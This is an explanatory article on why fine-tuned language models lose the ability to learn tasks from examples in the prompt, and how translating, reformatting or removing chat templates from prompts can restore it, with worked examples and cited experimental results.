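# Recovering the few-shot ability that language models lose in fine-tuning by translating or reformatting the prompt

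## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to lose its few-shot ability?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then on a smaller and more selective set so that it does a particular job or answers requests. After the first stage alone, a capable model can often pick up a simple task from a few examples in its prompt, the text it receives as input. After the second stage, it is often worse at this. In some experiments, researchers restored the ability by changing only the language, layout or wording of the prompt, without changing the model. These results bear on whether further training removes a model's earlier abilities or only changes when the model uses them.

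### Predicting text and picking up tasks from it

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks a likely one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next in the training text more probable. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

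In-context learning, or few-shot ability, means doing a task from examples in the prompt with no change to the weights. Pretraining has no separate step for teaching tasks, but ordinary text is full of lists, tables, glossaries and exercises with answers, and a model that continues such patterns well can do a task laid out as a pattern. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied this ability in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, using GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They compared "few-shot" prompts, which usually held 10 to 100 examples, with "one-shot" prompts, which held one, and "zero-shot" prompts, which held only an instruction. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

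Take a made-up prompt of seven lines:

```
The train was late.
THE TRAIN WAS LATE.
My sister plays the cello.
MY SISTER PLAYS THE CELLO.
It rained all night.
IT RAINED ALL NIGHT.
What is the capital of France?
```

A model that follows the examples rewrites the question in capitals, while one that follows its training in answering requests writes "Paris". (The prompt is an illustration, and neither answer is a reported result.) "Paris" is correct, and it would be the better answer if the last line stood alone. It is a failure only because it ignores the three worked examples above that line. A model that loses its few-shot ability may therefore not seem less intelligent.

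It is less clear what happens inside the model when it follows such examples. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats in-context learning as a form of pattern completion. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task on the spot or recognizes one from pretraining. If the examples mostly help a model recognize a task, fine-tuning could disrupt that recognition but leave the skill itself intact.

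Showing that models do use the examples is easier. He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, tested Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta, on 480 small sorting problems. The two categories had arbitrary labels, so the model could learn which label went with which category only from the examples. It chose correctly 66.9% of the time with correct examples and 49.2% of the time with none, which is about chance. When He and Hu swapped the labels in the examples, accuracy fell to 36.3%, far enough below chance to mean that the model was often following the swapped labels.

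### Fine-tuning and the chat template

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model that changes its weights. The older form trains the model for one task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, and according to Brown and colleagues it usually needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Instruction tuning trains the model on many kinds of requests, each paired with a good answer. An instruction-tuned model answers a question, whereas a base model might continue with more questions of the same sort. Most chatbot users have only ever dealt with instruction-tuned models.

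Instruction-tuning data usually take the form of a conversation. The model still needs one sequence of tokens, so developers convert the conversation with a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that maintains a widely used library for running such models, stresses that a chat model remains a program for continuing tokens. The template only changes what it has to continue. Here is the capitals prompt in both forms, with the special tokens described in words:

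| Part of the input | Without the template | With the template |
|---|---|---|
| Before the text | nothing | a marker that opens the user's turn |
| The text | the seven lines | the same seven lines |
| After the text | a line break | a marker that closes the user's turn, then one that opens the assistant's turn |
| What would naturally come next | an eighth line | a reply to the user |

The wording of the task is the same in both columns, but the last row suggests why the model might answer in capitals in one case and write "Paris" in the other.

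The markers are arbitrary, but models depend on them heavily. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models that different developers made from the same base model, Mistral-7B, with different markers. It warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse. If a programmer leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message. A programmer can also follow that marker with the opening words of the answer, called a response prefix, which the model then has to continue.

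In common evaluation software, one switch controls whether a test uses the chat template. lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, the guide to one such program, notes that the switch also removes the space that otherwise separates question from answer, so comparing runs with and without the template can change more than the markers.

### What the fine-tuning data contain

The fine-tuning distribution is the kinds of prompts and answers in the fine-tuning data, and it is nearly always narrower than the pretraining text. Brown and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer in-context learning, because a large model trained on narrow data can fit that data too closely and do poorly outside it.

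Few-shot ability depends most on what the fine-tuning data leave out. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that few answers in commonly used open instruction data depend on material in the prompt. A model can often answer from what it learned in pretraining, so this training does little to teach it to use anything in the prompt beyond the request itself. In the capitals example, the closing question resembles thousands of training questions that were followed by a factual answer. Presumably almost none were followed by the same question in capital letters. One possible result is format specialization, the tendency to answer in the format of the training data regardless of the prompt.

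Developers can also put worked examples into the fine-tuning prompts, but this does not guarantee that the model will learn to use them well. *Contrast Matters* (2026) compared ways of choosing those examples across 32 combinations of models and settings, in translation and in turning questions into database queries or other formal code. Models trained with randomly chosen examples later gained little from having closely related ones in the prompt. Models trained with very similar examples tended to copy answers from them and did worse on questions that had no close match.

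### Few-shot gain is not accuracy

To say that fine-tuning has damaged few-shot ability, one needs a measure of it. The obvious candidate is few-shot gain: accuracy with examples in the prompt minus accuracy without them. For GPT-3 on TriviaQA it was 6.9 points. The trouble is that a difference can shrink from either end, as some invented numbers show:

| Invented case | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with examples | Few-shot gain |
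|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Fine-tuned model A | 68% | 70% | 2 points |
| Fine-tuned model B | 50% | 52% | 2 points |

Both fine-tuned models have a gain of 2 points. Model A still gets 70% with examples and has improved to nearly that score without them. Model B has lost 18 points on the prompts where examples used to help. Judged by the last column alone, the two models would seem equally damaged.

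Real measurements mix the two cases. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to answer humanities questions from the exam benchmark MMLU without examples. On humanities questions, its accuracy without examples rose from 63.6% to 69.3%, while its accuracy with seven examples fell from 70.1% to 66.1%. The few-shot gain therefore fell from 6.5 points to −3.2. Of that 9.7-point drop, 5.7 points came from higher accuracy without examples and 4 from lower accuracy with them. The starting model had probably already been through instruction tuning, so the figures describe a further round of fine-tuning rather than the first fine-tuning of a base model.

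In another run, Lee and colleagues included prompts with examples in the training and updated only part of the model. On social-science questions, accuracy with seven examples then barely moved, from 75.3% to 75.6%. Accuracy without examples rose by almost 8 points, to 78.0%, so the gain from examples still fell, from 5.2 points to −2.4. This is close to the invented model A, though the negative gain means that the examples now made the answers slightly worse.

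Something similar probably affects most comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes that training on human feedback, which uses people's judgements of answers to adjust the model, particularly improves performance without examples. The gain from adding examples would then tend to shrink even if accuracy with examples stayed the same.

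Steady accuracy with examples doesn't prove that a model has kept its few-shot ability either. Model A might have stopped using the examples and be answering from its weights. Ruling that out requires a task that a model can't solve from knowledge alone, such as He and Hu's, which uses arbitrary labels. Accuracy without examples was 49.2% both before and after fine-tuning, so any change in the gain had to come from the prompts with examples. After 5,000 steps of instruction tuning on all the weights, accuracy with correct examples fell from 66.9% to 62.3%, which reduced the gain from 17.7 points to 13.1. He and Hu's measure instead subtracts accuracy with swapped labels, and its margins of error before and after fine-tuning overlap. I read this as a modest loss at most, and it shows that a collapse is far from inevitable.

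### Suppressed or erased

If accuracy with examples really has dropped, the few-shot ability may have been suppressed or erased. It is suppressed if the model still has it but does not use it on ordinary prompts, and erased if the weights no longer support it. A model that answers "Paris" to the capitals prompt produces the same output in either case.

In an experiment reported in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning first suppressed a language and later erased it, so which of the two had happened depended on how long the fine-tuning had run. Luo and colleagues pretrained a small model on passages in English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French almost disappeared from its output well before the hundredth training step, but until about step 100 the model's internal states still distinguished a coherent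 French sentence from the same tokens in random order. A model that went back to French data before that point recovered the language at once, but relearning went much worse after it. Luo and colleagues found the same order with English and Turkish, but in larger models that write computer code it appeared only in limited cases.

Most researchers cannot follow a model's training in this way, but they can vary the prompt they give the finished model. If the model fails at a task with one prompt and succeeds with another, its unchanged weights must still support the task, unless the new prompt itself supplied the missing skill. Success after retraining is weaker evidence, because even a few training steps may teach the model the task again.

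Wang and colleagues reasoned this way about a simpler ability, finding a given sentence in a long text. Most of the instruction-tuned models they tested did worse at this than their base models when the prompt had a chat template. Errors fell when the researchers removed the template. Llama-2-13B-Chat reproduced 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. Wang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had not eliminated the ability. Learning a task from examples takes more than finding a sentence, but a model that cannot find the examples in its prompt is unlikely to learn from them.

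A prompt that restores a lost task may do so by supplying the skill. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, restored lost tasks by giving models the opening part of a correct explanation, but recognized that the models might still have the skill or might only be using the partial solution. So they searched for meaningless strings of tokens to add to the prompt, and recovered over 90% of the forgotten answers they sampled. This still leaves some doubt, because the search optimized a separate string for each question to produce the correct answer or explanation. A change that treats every question alike is better evidence, because it cannot carry each question's answer.

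If a prompt succeeds, the ability survived fine-tuning at least in part, but a failed prompt is only weak evidence that the ability was lost, since a different prompt might have worked.

### Four ways to change the prompt

A prompt transformation changes a prompt's language, format or wording but keeps the task the same. Researchers have tried four main kinds on fine-tuned models, and the capitals example can illustrate each one.

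Translation would put all seven lines into another language, such as Spanish, in the hope that most of the fine-tuning data were in English. Japanese would not work, because it has no capital letters. Translating the prompt and then translating the model's answer back is conjugate prompting. Removing the chat template takes away the markers around the seven lines but leaves the lines themselves unchanged. A completion-style prompt also has no template, but it rewrites the task as plain text for the model to continue. For example, it might put "Original" before each sentence and "In capitals" before each copy, and end after the last "In capitals". Rewording keeps the language and the template but changes or adds a few words, such as a line asking the model to treat the final question like the sentences above it.

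## How does fine-tuning make a model ignore the examples in its prompt?

Whether a new prompt can restore a lost ability depends on how fine-tuning removed it. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) gave an influential early explanation in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They fine-tuned a model on one narrow task and found that within a few hundred training steps it could no longer do most other tasks from examples in its prompt. They proposed that the model had learned a format for its answers and now used that format for everything.

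### Fine-tuning on one true-or-false task

The model was mT5 XXL, a multilingual model from Google with 13 billion weights. It has an encoder that processes the prompt and a decoder that generates the answer. Most chatbots today run on decoder-only models, which use a single network to continue the text.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on RTE, a set of 2,490 sentence pairs. The model decides whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, and the answer is always "True" or "False". The training prompts contained no worked examples. Each step used 64 pairs, so 1,000 steps covered the set about 26 times. Accuracy on RTE rose from 47.65%, about chance, to 92.06%.

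They then tested the model on eight other tasks, with one or four examples in the prompt. The table gives the one-example scores. Its last column comes from a separate run in which they fine-tuned the same base model on OpenbookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions answered with A, B, C or D.

| Test task | What the model should write | Base model | After RTE | After OpenbookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
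| CB (does one sentence follow from another?) | "True", "False" or "Neither" | 46.43 | 73.21 | 0.00 |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense twice?) | "True" or "False" | 49.69 | 50.00 | 0.00 |
| TriviaQA | a short factual answer | 17.58 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Web Questions | a short factual answer | 9.70 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| English to German | a translation | 3.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English to Romanian | a translation | 1.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
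| XSum | a one-sentence summary | 6.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WikiLingua | a summary | 4.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four rows are percentages of correct answers. The others measure overlap with a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

After fine-tuning on RTE, the model scored zero or nearly zero on six of the eight tasks. More examples did not help. With four in the prompt, the TriviaQA score fell from 19.02% to 0.11%. The other two tasks, CB and WiC, were the only ones with true-or-false answers. CB improved a good deal, though it has only 56 test questions and the rise amounts to 15 more correct answers. WiC stayed at about 50%, which a model can reach by guessing. The average over all eight tasks obscures most of these changes, since it fell by only about two points because the gain on CB made up for most of the losses.

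These figures have two limitations. The base model was already poor at most of the tasks, scoring 17.58% on TriviaQA with one example, where GPT-3 scored 68.0%. The published comparison also has no scores without examples on the eight tasks, so it shows that accuracy with examples collapsed but not how much the examples helped. A model that answers "True" to a trivia question is ignoring the question as well as the example above it, so the loss was much broader than a failure to learn from examples.

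### The same format for every answer

Wang and colleagues counted how often the model wrote "True" or "False" when the prompt asked for something else. After 300 steps of training on RTE, 90% of its outputs on TriviaQA were one of those two words. After 500 steps, more than 99% of its outputs were "True" or "False" when the prompt asked for a translation from English into German. In another test, the prompt asked for a summary of a news story about Lewis Hamilton winning the Italian Grand Prix. The fine-tuned model wrote "True", while the base model wrote a summary that mistakenly said he had won the British Grand Prix.

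They called this format specialization. They used "format" to mean whatever the fine-tuning sequences have in common that sets them apart from all the text a model could produce, including their language, length, style, punctuation and capitalization. The definition is broad enough to cover a training set that is all in English, or one in which every answer is a polite paragraph.

The OpenbookQA run is better evidence for this than the RTE run. After fine-tuning on RTE, the model might have kept its CB score because the two tasks test nearly the same skill, whatever the format. But after fine-tuning on OpenbookQA, its scores on CB and WiC both fell to zero. Picking "True" or "False" at random would get about half of WiC right, so a score of zero means the model never gave the correct answer. Presumably it was writing letters instead.

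Fine-tuning on a task with longer answers did similar but less obvious damage. Wang and colleagues also trained mT5 XXL to translate English into French. After this training, its scores with four examples in the prompt fell from 19.02% to 3.15% on TriviaQA and from 8.83 to 0.18 on English-to-German translation. In the sample outputs, the model translated an English sentence into fluent French even though the prompt's example was a translation into German. Asked where Harley-Davidson has its headquarters, it repeated the question, gave the right answer (Milwaukee, Wisconsin), then wrote more questions and answers. TriviaQA and Web Questions count only exact matches, so an answer like this scores nothing even though it shows that the model had retained the fact.

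### The model learns the format first

To find out when the model learns the format, Wang and colleagues made a second version of RTE with the labels shuffled among the sentence pairs. Every answer was still "True" or "False" but no longer depended on the sentences, so the format was almost the only thing left to learn.

At each step, the training algorithm computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to change the weights so that the training answers become more probable. They computed this gradient twice on the same sentence pairs, once with the real labels and once with the shuffled ones, and measured the angle between the two:

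cosine similarity = (g · g_format) / (‖g‖ ‖g_format‖)

Here g is the gradient from the real labels and g_format is the gradient from the shuffled ones. A similarity of 1 means that both would change the weights in the same direction, and 0 means that the directions are unrelated. At step 0 the similarity was close to 1, so the real labels changed the weights in almost the same direction as meaningless labels would have. By step 400 of training on the real data, the similarity had dropped to around 0.2, and nearly all of the model's outputs on TriviaQA were already "True" or "False".

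The arithmetic of a training step makes this less surprising. As Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, set it out, each training answer pushes up the score of the correct token by one minus its current probability, and pushes down the score of every other token by that token's probability. Take two questions, one with the answer "True" and one with the answer "False", and some invented probabilities:

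| | "True" | "False" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability, on both questions | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Push from the "True" question | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Push from the "False" question | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Total | +0.6 | +0.6 | −1.2 |

If the two labels change places, the total stays the same. Both questions agree that the model should write one of the two words and nothing else, and this shared message outweighs their disagreement about which word. Once the model gives each word a probability of 50%, the pushes in this example cancel out. What remains to be learned is which question deserves which answer, and shuffling the labels destroys exactly that. (In a real model the gradient also depends on how the network represents each question, so the match is only approximate.)

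The base model already used this format some of the time. It got 47.65% of RTE questions right before any fine-tuning, so it must have answered "True" or "False" on at least that share of them. Fine-tuning made its preference for those words much stronger, and the preference spread to prompts that asked for something else. The gradient test shows that the preference formed early, but not that it caused the damage to the other tasks. Testing that would require a model to learn RTE without storing the format in its weights.

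### Keeping the format out of the weights

Wang and colleagues tried to do this with a method called ProMoT (prompt tuning with model tuning), which uses a soft prompt. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of such lists, in this case 100, that go in front of the input and don't correspond to any words. Training can adjust these numbers just as it adjusts weights.

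The first stage trains only the soft prompt, for 5,000 steps, and keeps the model's weights frozen. The format is learned first, so most of it should end up in the soft prompt. This stage alone brought accuracy on RTE to 91.34%. The second stage freezes the soft prompt but keeps it in front of every input, and trains the model's weights for up to 1,000 steps. Since the soft prompt already supplies the format, the weights need to learn little of it. Afterwards, the user keeps the soft prompt for tasks that share RTE's format and removes it for all others.

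The resulting model scored 92.78% on RTE, slightly higher than the ordinary fine-tuned model. Without the soft prompt, and with one example, it scored 17.64% on TriviaQA, compared with 17.58% for the base model and 0.15% for the ordinary fine-tuned model. Its XSum score was 7.02, a little above the base model's. It kept only some of the base model's translation ability, scoring 2.02 on English to German, about half the base model's score.

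After ProMoT training on English to French, the model also translated better into other languages without the soft prompt. Its score for English to German rose from 3.97 to 15.52, and for English to Romanian from 1.82 to 18.54. Training had evidently changed the weights in a way that helped translation in general, without making the model answer everything in French. This makes it less likely that ProMoT works simply because the soft prompt handles most of the task and leaves the second stage little to change in the weights. However, the same model's XSum score fell from 6.41 to 1.49, so ProMoT did not prevent every loss.

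Wang and colleagues tried several simpler versions of the method on RTE, and they failed. Training the soft prompt and the weights at the same time left the TriviaQA score at 0.75%. Using a fixed soft prompt of random numbers left it at 0.83%, and putting a worked RTE example in ordinary language before every training question left it at 0.03%. All three versions scored zero on translation and summarization.

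The last failure is the most relevant to few-shot ability, because the model stopped using the examples in its prompt even though it was trained with them. In training, the answers in the examples and the answers the model had to give were all "True" or "False". The model never saw a prompt whose example had an answer in a different format, so it had no opportunity to learn to take the format from the example. With the same kind of example added to ProMoT training, the model scored 17.82% on TriviaQA, so the examples did no harm once something else supplied the format.

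In the French run, Wang and colleagues also replaced the soft prompt with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable numbers alongside the model's weights. The model then scored about 5% on TriviaQA, compared with 13.63% with the soft prompt. They suggested that a soft prompt may resemble a description of the format in ordinary text, but did not test this.

### Prompts that already looked different

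ProMoT changes how a model is trained, so it can't help a model that has already lost its few-shot ability. Transforming the prompt might help such a model if the damage is confined to prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. The mT5 experiments give some reason to doubt this, since nearly all the test prompts already looked different from that data.

An RTE prompt contained two sentences, followed by a question about whether the second was true or false. The TriviaQA prompts had "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer. The translation prompts began with an instruction to translate from one named language to another, and the summarization prompts had an article followed by the words "One sentence summary". None of these prompts had a chat template to remove. The model wrote "True" or "False" in response to the TriviaQA, translation and summarization prompts, even though each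 contained at least one worked example with an answer in the right format.

The model probably learned to ignore the prompt's format because training on RTE alone never penalized it for doing so. Over 1,000 steps, it saw 64,000 questions, counting repeats, each with one of the same two answers. Both "answer true or false when the prompt looks like RTE" and "always answer true or false" fit this data perfectly.

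Mainly as a comparison for ProMoT, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned mT5 XXL in the ordinary way on a mixture of RTE and English-to-French translation. With one example in the prompt, the model then scored 15.76% on TriviaQA, not far below the base model's 17.58%, and its score on Web Questions did not change. Fine-tuning on either task alone had ruined its TriviaQA score. With two formats in the data, the model had to use the prompt to decide which one to follow, and this seems to have left it able to answer trivia questions in a different format.

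Results on other tasks were worse. The English-to-German score still fell from 3.97 to 0.88, perhaps because the German prompts looked so much like the French ones. But similarity is at best an incomplete explanation, because the XSum score fell from 6.41 to 0.44 and a summarization prompt resembles neither of the training tasks. Still, the result gives some reason to expect prompt transformations to work better in instruction-tuned models, whose training data contain many formats, than in a model fine-tuned on only one.

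Ren and colleagues found more direct evidence, in recent decoder-only models, that the damage can be limited to one format. They trained a base model to answer MMLU questions in one response format, then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, in either the same format or another. The model became much worse at following the MMLU instructions when the formats matched. When they differed, it largely kept that ability, and the damage appeared in the format used for GSM8K instead. Swapping the two formats reversed the pattern, and the model learned GSM8K in every case.

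Ren and colleagues attribute the loss to a slow process they call erosion. An MMLU question calls for a single letter, but GSM8K answers tend to open with words such as "To solve this". Each training step makes such openings slightly more probable, which gradually lowers the probability of the letters on MMLU questions. When they left out the training tokens that clashed most strongly with the model's predictions, other kinds of forgetting decreased but the total probability of the four letters hardly changed. This fits their view that the loss came from many small changes.

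The result from Ren and colleagues is compatible with the mT5 result, but it describes a different situation. They deliberately trained the behaviour they wanted to protect, in a known format, just before the second round of fine-tuning. The mT5 base model had picked up its few-shot ability in pretraining and was not very good at it. Ren and colleagues also measured whether the model followed instructions about its answers, not whether it could learn a task from examples.

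### How far the finding extends to other models

Wang and colleagues repeated the French experiment on one decoder-only model, PaLM 8B. With one example in the prompt, its TriviaQA score fell only from 44.69% to 37.09%, whereas the same training had reduced the score of mT5 XL, a smaller relative of the main model, from 12.13% to 0.83%. PaLM's translation scores fell much further, from 23.85 to 3.77 for English to German and from 19.89 to 4.02 for English to Romanian. PaLM was therefore much less likely to use the new format for trivia questions, but it lost most of its ability on the tasks closest to the training data. The models differ in size, pretraining and starting ability as well as in design, so we can't conclude from this comparison that decoder-only models are more robust.

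Similar evidence comes from models that take images as well as text. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision, whose language part is decoder-only, to count objects in pictures. Afterwards the model began to include numbers in its descriptions of unrelated images, such as "2 photos in the photo". The more likely number words became in captions, the more performance fell on eight other benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across training steps and training methods. Training the model on a different specialized task restored some of the lost performance. That training may have taught some useful skills, but it seems unlikely to have retaught all the lost ones, so at least part of the loss looks like suppression.

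Zhu and colleagues also found that the damage depended on which weights they changed. After five specialized tasks in a row, training the whole language part lowered scores on the other benchmarks by 23.3 points, while training only its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, lowered them by 0.6. However, they did not test few-shot prompts, and Lee and colleagues' analysis of a simplified model suggests that changing all the attention weights can itself harm in-context learning.

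Format specialization cannot fully explain why fine-tuned models ignore examples. The experiments in *Contrast Matters* used decoder-only base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In the translation tests, the researchers fine-tuned models to translate from English without examples in the prompt, then gave them prompts that included a sentence very similar to the one they had to translate, along with its translation. The fine-tuned models did worse on these prompts than the base models had. A format mismatch cannot explain this result, because the task and format were the same in training and testing, and the answer was always a translation into the same language.

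Putting randomly chosen examples in the training prompts made this worse, much as the added RTE example had failed to help mT5. *Contrast Matters* tracked the change during training with a test in which one example was a paraphrase of the sentence to be translated, with the correct translation attached, and the rest were random. A model that uses its examples should stay close to that translation. Models trained with random examples did so steadily less as training went on. They had learned to rely on their weights, presumably because a random example almost never contained anything useful. The tendency to stay close to the translation held steady or grew when training mixed random examples with closely related ones, including prompts with a single related example among unrelated ones.

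This second kind of loss may be harder to undo by changing the prompt. If a model answers "True" to everything, a new prompt might be enough to break that habit. But a model that translates correctly while ignoring its examples is already using the right format, so a prompt that only breaks the format habit would not make it more likely to use the examples.

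## Why would changing the prompt bring the ability back?

If a fine-tuned model ignores the examples in its prompt only when the prompt resembles its fine-tuning data, then putting the same request in an unfamiliar form should make it use them again. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) introduced a method based on this idea, called conjugate prompting. This account of the work relies on how later papers describe it.

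### The procedure and its two conditions

The user chooses a transformation T, gives the model the transformed prompt T(x) in place of the original prompt x, and then undoes T on whatever the model writes:

answer = T⁻¹(model(T(x)))

Mathematicians use the word "conjugation" for this pattern of making a change, doing something and then reversing the change.

Suppose T translates the capitals prompt into Spanish. The last line becomes "¿Cuál es la capital de Francia?", and a model that follows the examples writes "¿CUÁL ES LA CAPITAL DE FRANCIA?". Translating this back while keeping the capital letters gives the answer the examples called for. A model that writes "París" has still failed, because translating that back only gives "Paris". Other transformations leave less to undo. After removing the chat template, for instance, a program may only need to cut off any extra lines the model adds.

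T has to meet two conditions. First, the same ability must solve the task in its new form, which is why translating the capitals prompt into Japanese doesn't help. Translation is also a problem for English spelling correction, because it would remove the misspellings from the examples. Second, the transformed prompt must be further from the fine-tuning distribution than the original is. Spanish meets this condition if the fine-tuning data were nearly all in English, but not if they contained plenty of Spanish. Users often can't check this because they haven't seen the data.

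A good transformation moves the prompt away from the fine-tuning data while keeping it close to something common in pretraining. These two conditions can conflict. Writing every word backwards would take a prompt far from any fine-tuning data, but also far from the pretraining text in which the model learned to follow patterns.

### A mixture of tasks

The argument for conjugate prompting starts from the idea that a model must infer what kind of text it is continuing. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) describes this mathematically: the model implicitly infers a hidden concept from the prompt and uses it to predict what comes next. In the paper's theory, in-context learning arises when the pretraining text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple text generators that move between hidden states and produce a token at each step.

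Applied to tasks, the idea gives this formula:

p(y | x) = Σ p(task | x) · p(y | x, task)

Here x is the whole prompt, including its examples, and y is a possible answer. The term p(task | x) is the weight the model gives to each task it might be facing, and p(y | x, task) is the probability that it would write y if it were doing that task. The sum runs over all tasks. For the capitals prompt, the two tasks that matter are copying a line in capitals and answering a question.

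Damage to either term could make a model lose its few-shot ability. The argument for conjugate prompting is that fine-tuning mostly changes p(task | x), especially for prompts like the fine-tuning data, and leaves p(y | x, task) largely intact. On this view, the model can still copy in capitals but now treats the prompt as a question to answer. Sun and colleagues, who use a similar formula, attribute this "task inference" hypothesis to Kotha and colleagues. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) similarly divides task performance into "task alignment" and "underlying knowledge".

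### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Before fine-tuning, the odds that the model follows the examples rather than answering the question are 9 to 1 on both original and transformed prompts. Fine-tuning multiplies the odds of answering the question by 36 on original prompts, but only by 2 on transformed ones. The model is always wrong when it answers the question. When it follows the examples, it gets 90% of the original tasks right and 70% of the transformed ones. The second figure is lower to allow for the model's weaker Spanish and for mistakes in translating the answer back.

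| | Original prompt | Transformed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of following the examples, before fine-tuning | 9 : 1 | 9 : 1 |
| Odds after fine-tuning | 9 : 36 | 9 : 2 |
| Share of answers that follow the examples | 20% | 82% |
| Accuracy when following them | 90% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy after fine-tuning | 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 | 0.82 × 0.70 = 0.57 |
| Overall accuracy before fine-tuning | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 | 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 |

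The transformation more than triples the fine-tuned model's accuracy, even though it makes the task harder. If a is the accuracy on the transformed task when the model follows the examples, the transformation helps when 0.82 × a is greater than 0.18, so a only has to be above about 22%. Even a rather poor translation could therefore be worth using.

The base model does worse with the transformed prompt, at 63% compared with 81%. If a transformation improved the base model as much as the fine-tuned one, it would probably be making the task easier rather than undoing the effects of fine-tuning.

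The percentages assume that the model samples its answers according to their probabilities. In many tests, the model instead picks the most probable token at every step. If every prompt had the odds in the table, the fine-tuned model would then always answer the question with the original prompt and always follow the examples with the transformed one. Its accuracy would rise from zero to 70%. A modest shift in the odds can therefore look like a complete loss or recovery of the ability.

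The formula also suggests that adding more examples would be a simpler remedy. If each example were ten times as likely under the capitals task as under the alternative, two more would multiply the odds by 100 and outweigh a 36-fold shift. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) develop a theory in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* in which uncertainty about the type of task disappears exponentially fast after only a few examples.

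Fine-tuned models don't seem to behave this way. The mT5 model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on true-or-false questions did no better on trivia with four examples than with one. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B on single tasks, then tested each on the same kind of task. The base model tended to improve as they added examples, but the fine-tuned versions benefited little and often did worse with examples than without. So besides giving the model a stronger initial preference for one task, fine-tuning seems to reduce how much each example counts as evidence for another.

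### What the argument predicts for each change of prompt

Translation should help when the fine-tuning data are mostly in one language and the base model could already do the task in another. The best choice would be a language that is common in pretraining and rare in fine-tuning. A very rare language would also be rare in pretraining, so the base model might not have learned to do the task in it.

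Removing the chat template looks more promising. If a model was fine-tuned entirely on conversations, the template's markers appear in every fine-tuning prompt and in hardly any pretraining text, so they distinguish the two almost perfectly. Removing them doesn't change the wording of the task, so the model should lose little of its skill.

A completion-style prompt should further reduce the influence of the fine-tuning data, because it replaces the wording of a request as well as the markers. But a clear layout can also help a base model recognize the task, so part of any improvement might come from a better prompt rather than from recovered ability. The comparison with the base model would show whether it does.

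Rewording the prompt should help least, because the new prompt still looks mostly like the fine-tuning data. If adding a few words does restore the ability, they may work in a different way, such as by specifying which task to do. That would also raise p(task | x), but conjugate prompting relies on the new prompt being unfamiliar, and plain instructions are common in instruction-tuning data.

### Evidence that the skill survives

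The argument depends on fine-tuning having left p(y | x, task) mostly unchanged. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on one task after another and tested them on other tasks along the way. After fine-tuning on a series of classification tasks, Llama-2-7B-chat's average score on four general tests fell by 4.5 points without examples and by 19.6 points with five examples. On HellaSwag, where the model picks a sensible continuation of a passage, its score with examples fell from 58.95 to 24.21.

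Jiang and colleagues then looked for the signal inside the model that represents the current task. They focused on attention heads, which are small components that carry information between positions in the text. They gave the model prompts whose examples had shuffled labels, which usually led to wrong answers. They then replaced one head's output at a time with its average output on prompts with correct examples, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. The ten heads with the largest effect seemed to carry information about the task, and the sum of their average outputs is a list of numbers called a function vector.

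Jiang and colleagues took the function vector for a test task from the original model and added it to the fine-tuned model's internal state while it answered. On HellaSwag, this raised the score by 7.3 points on average, with no change to the weights. The gains from adding a vector are somewhat inflated, since they tried five layers of the network and reported the best result. The added vector might also have brought some of the lost skill with it. But subtracting the vector for the newly trained task also helped, raising one HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1, and a subtraction can hardly supply a missing skill. This fits the idea that the new task was interfering with the old one.

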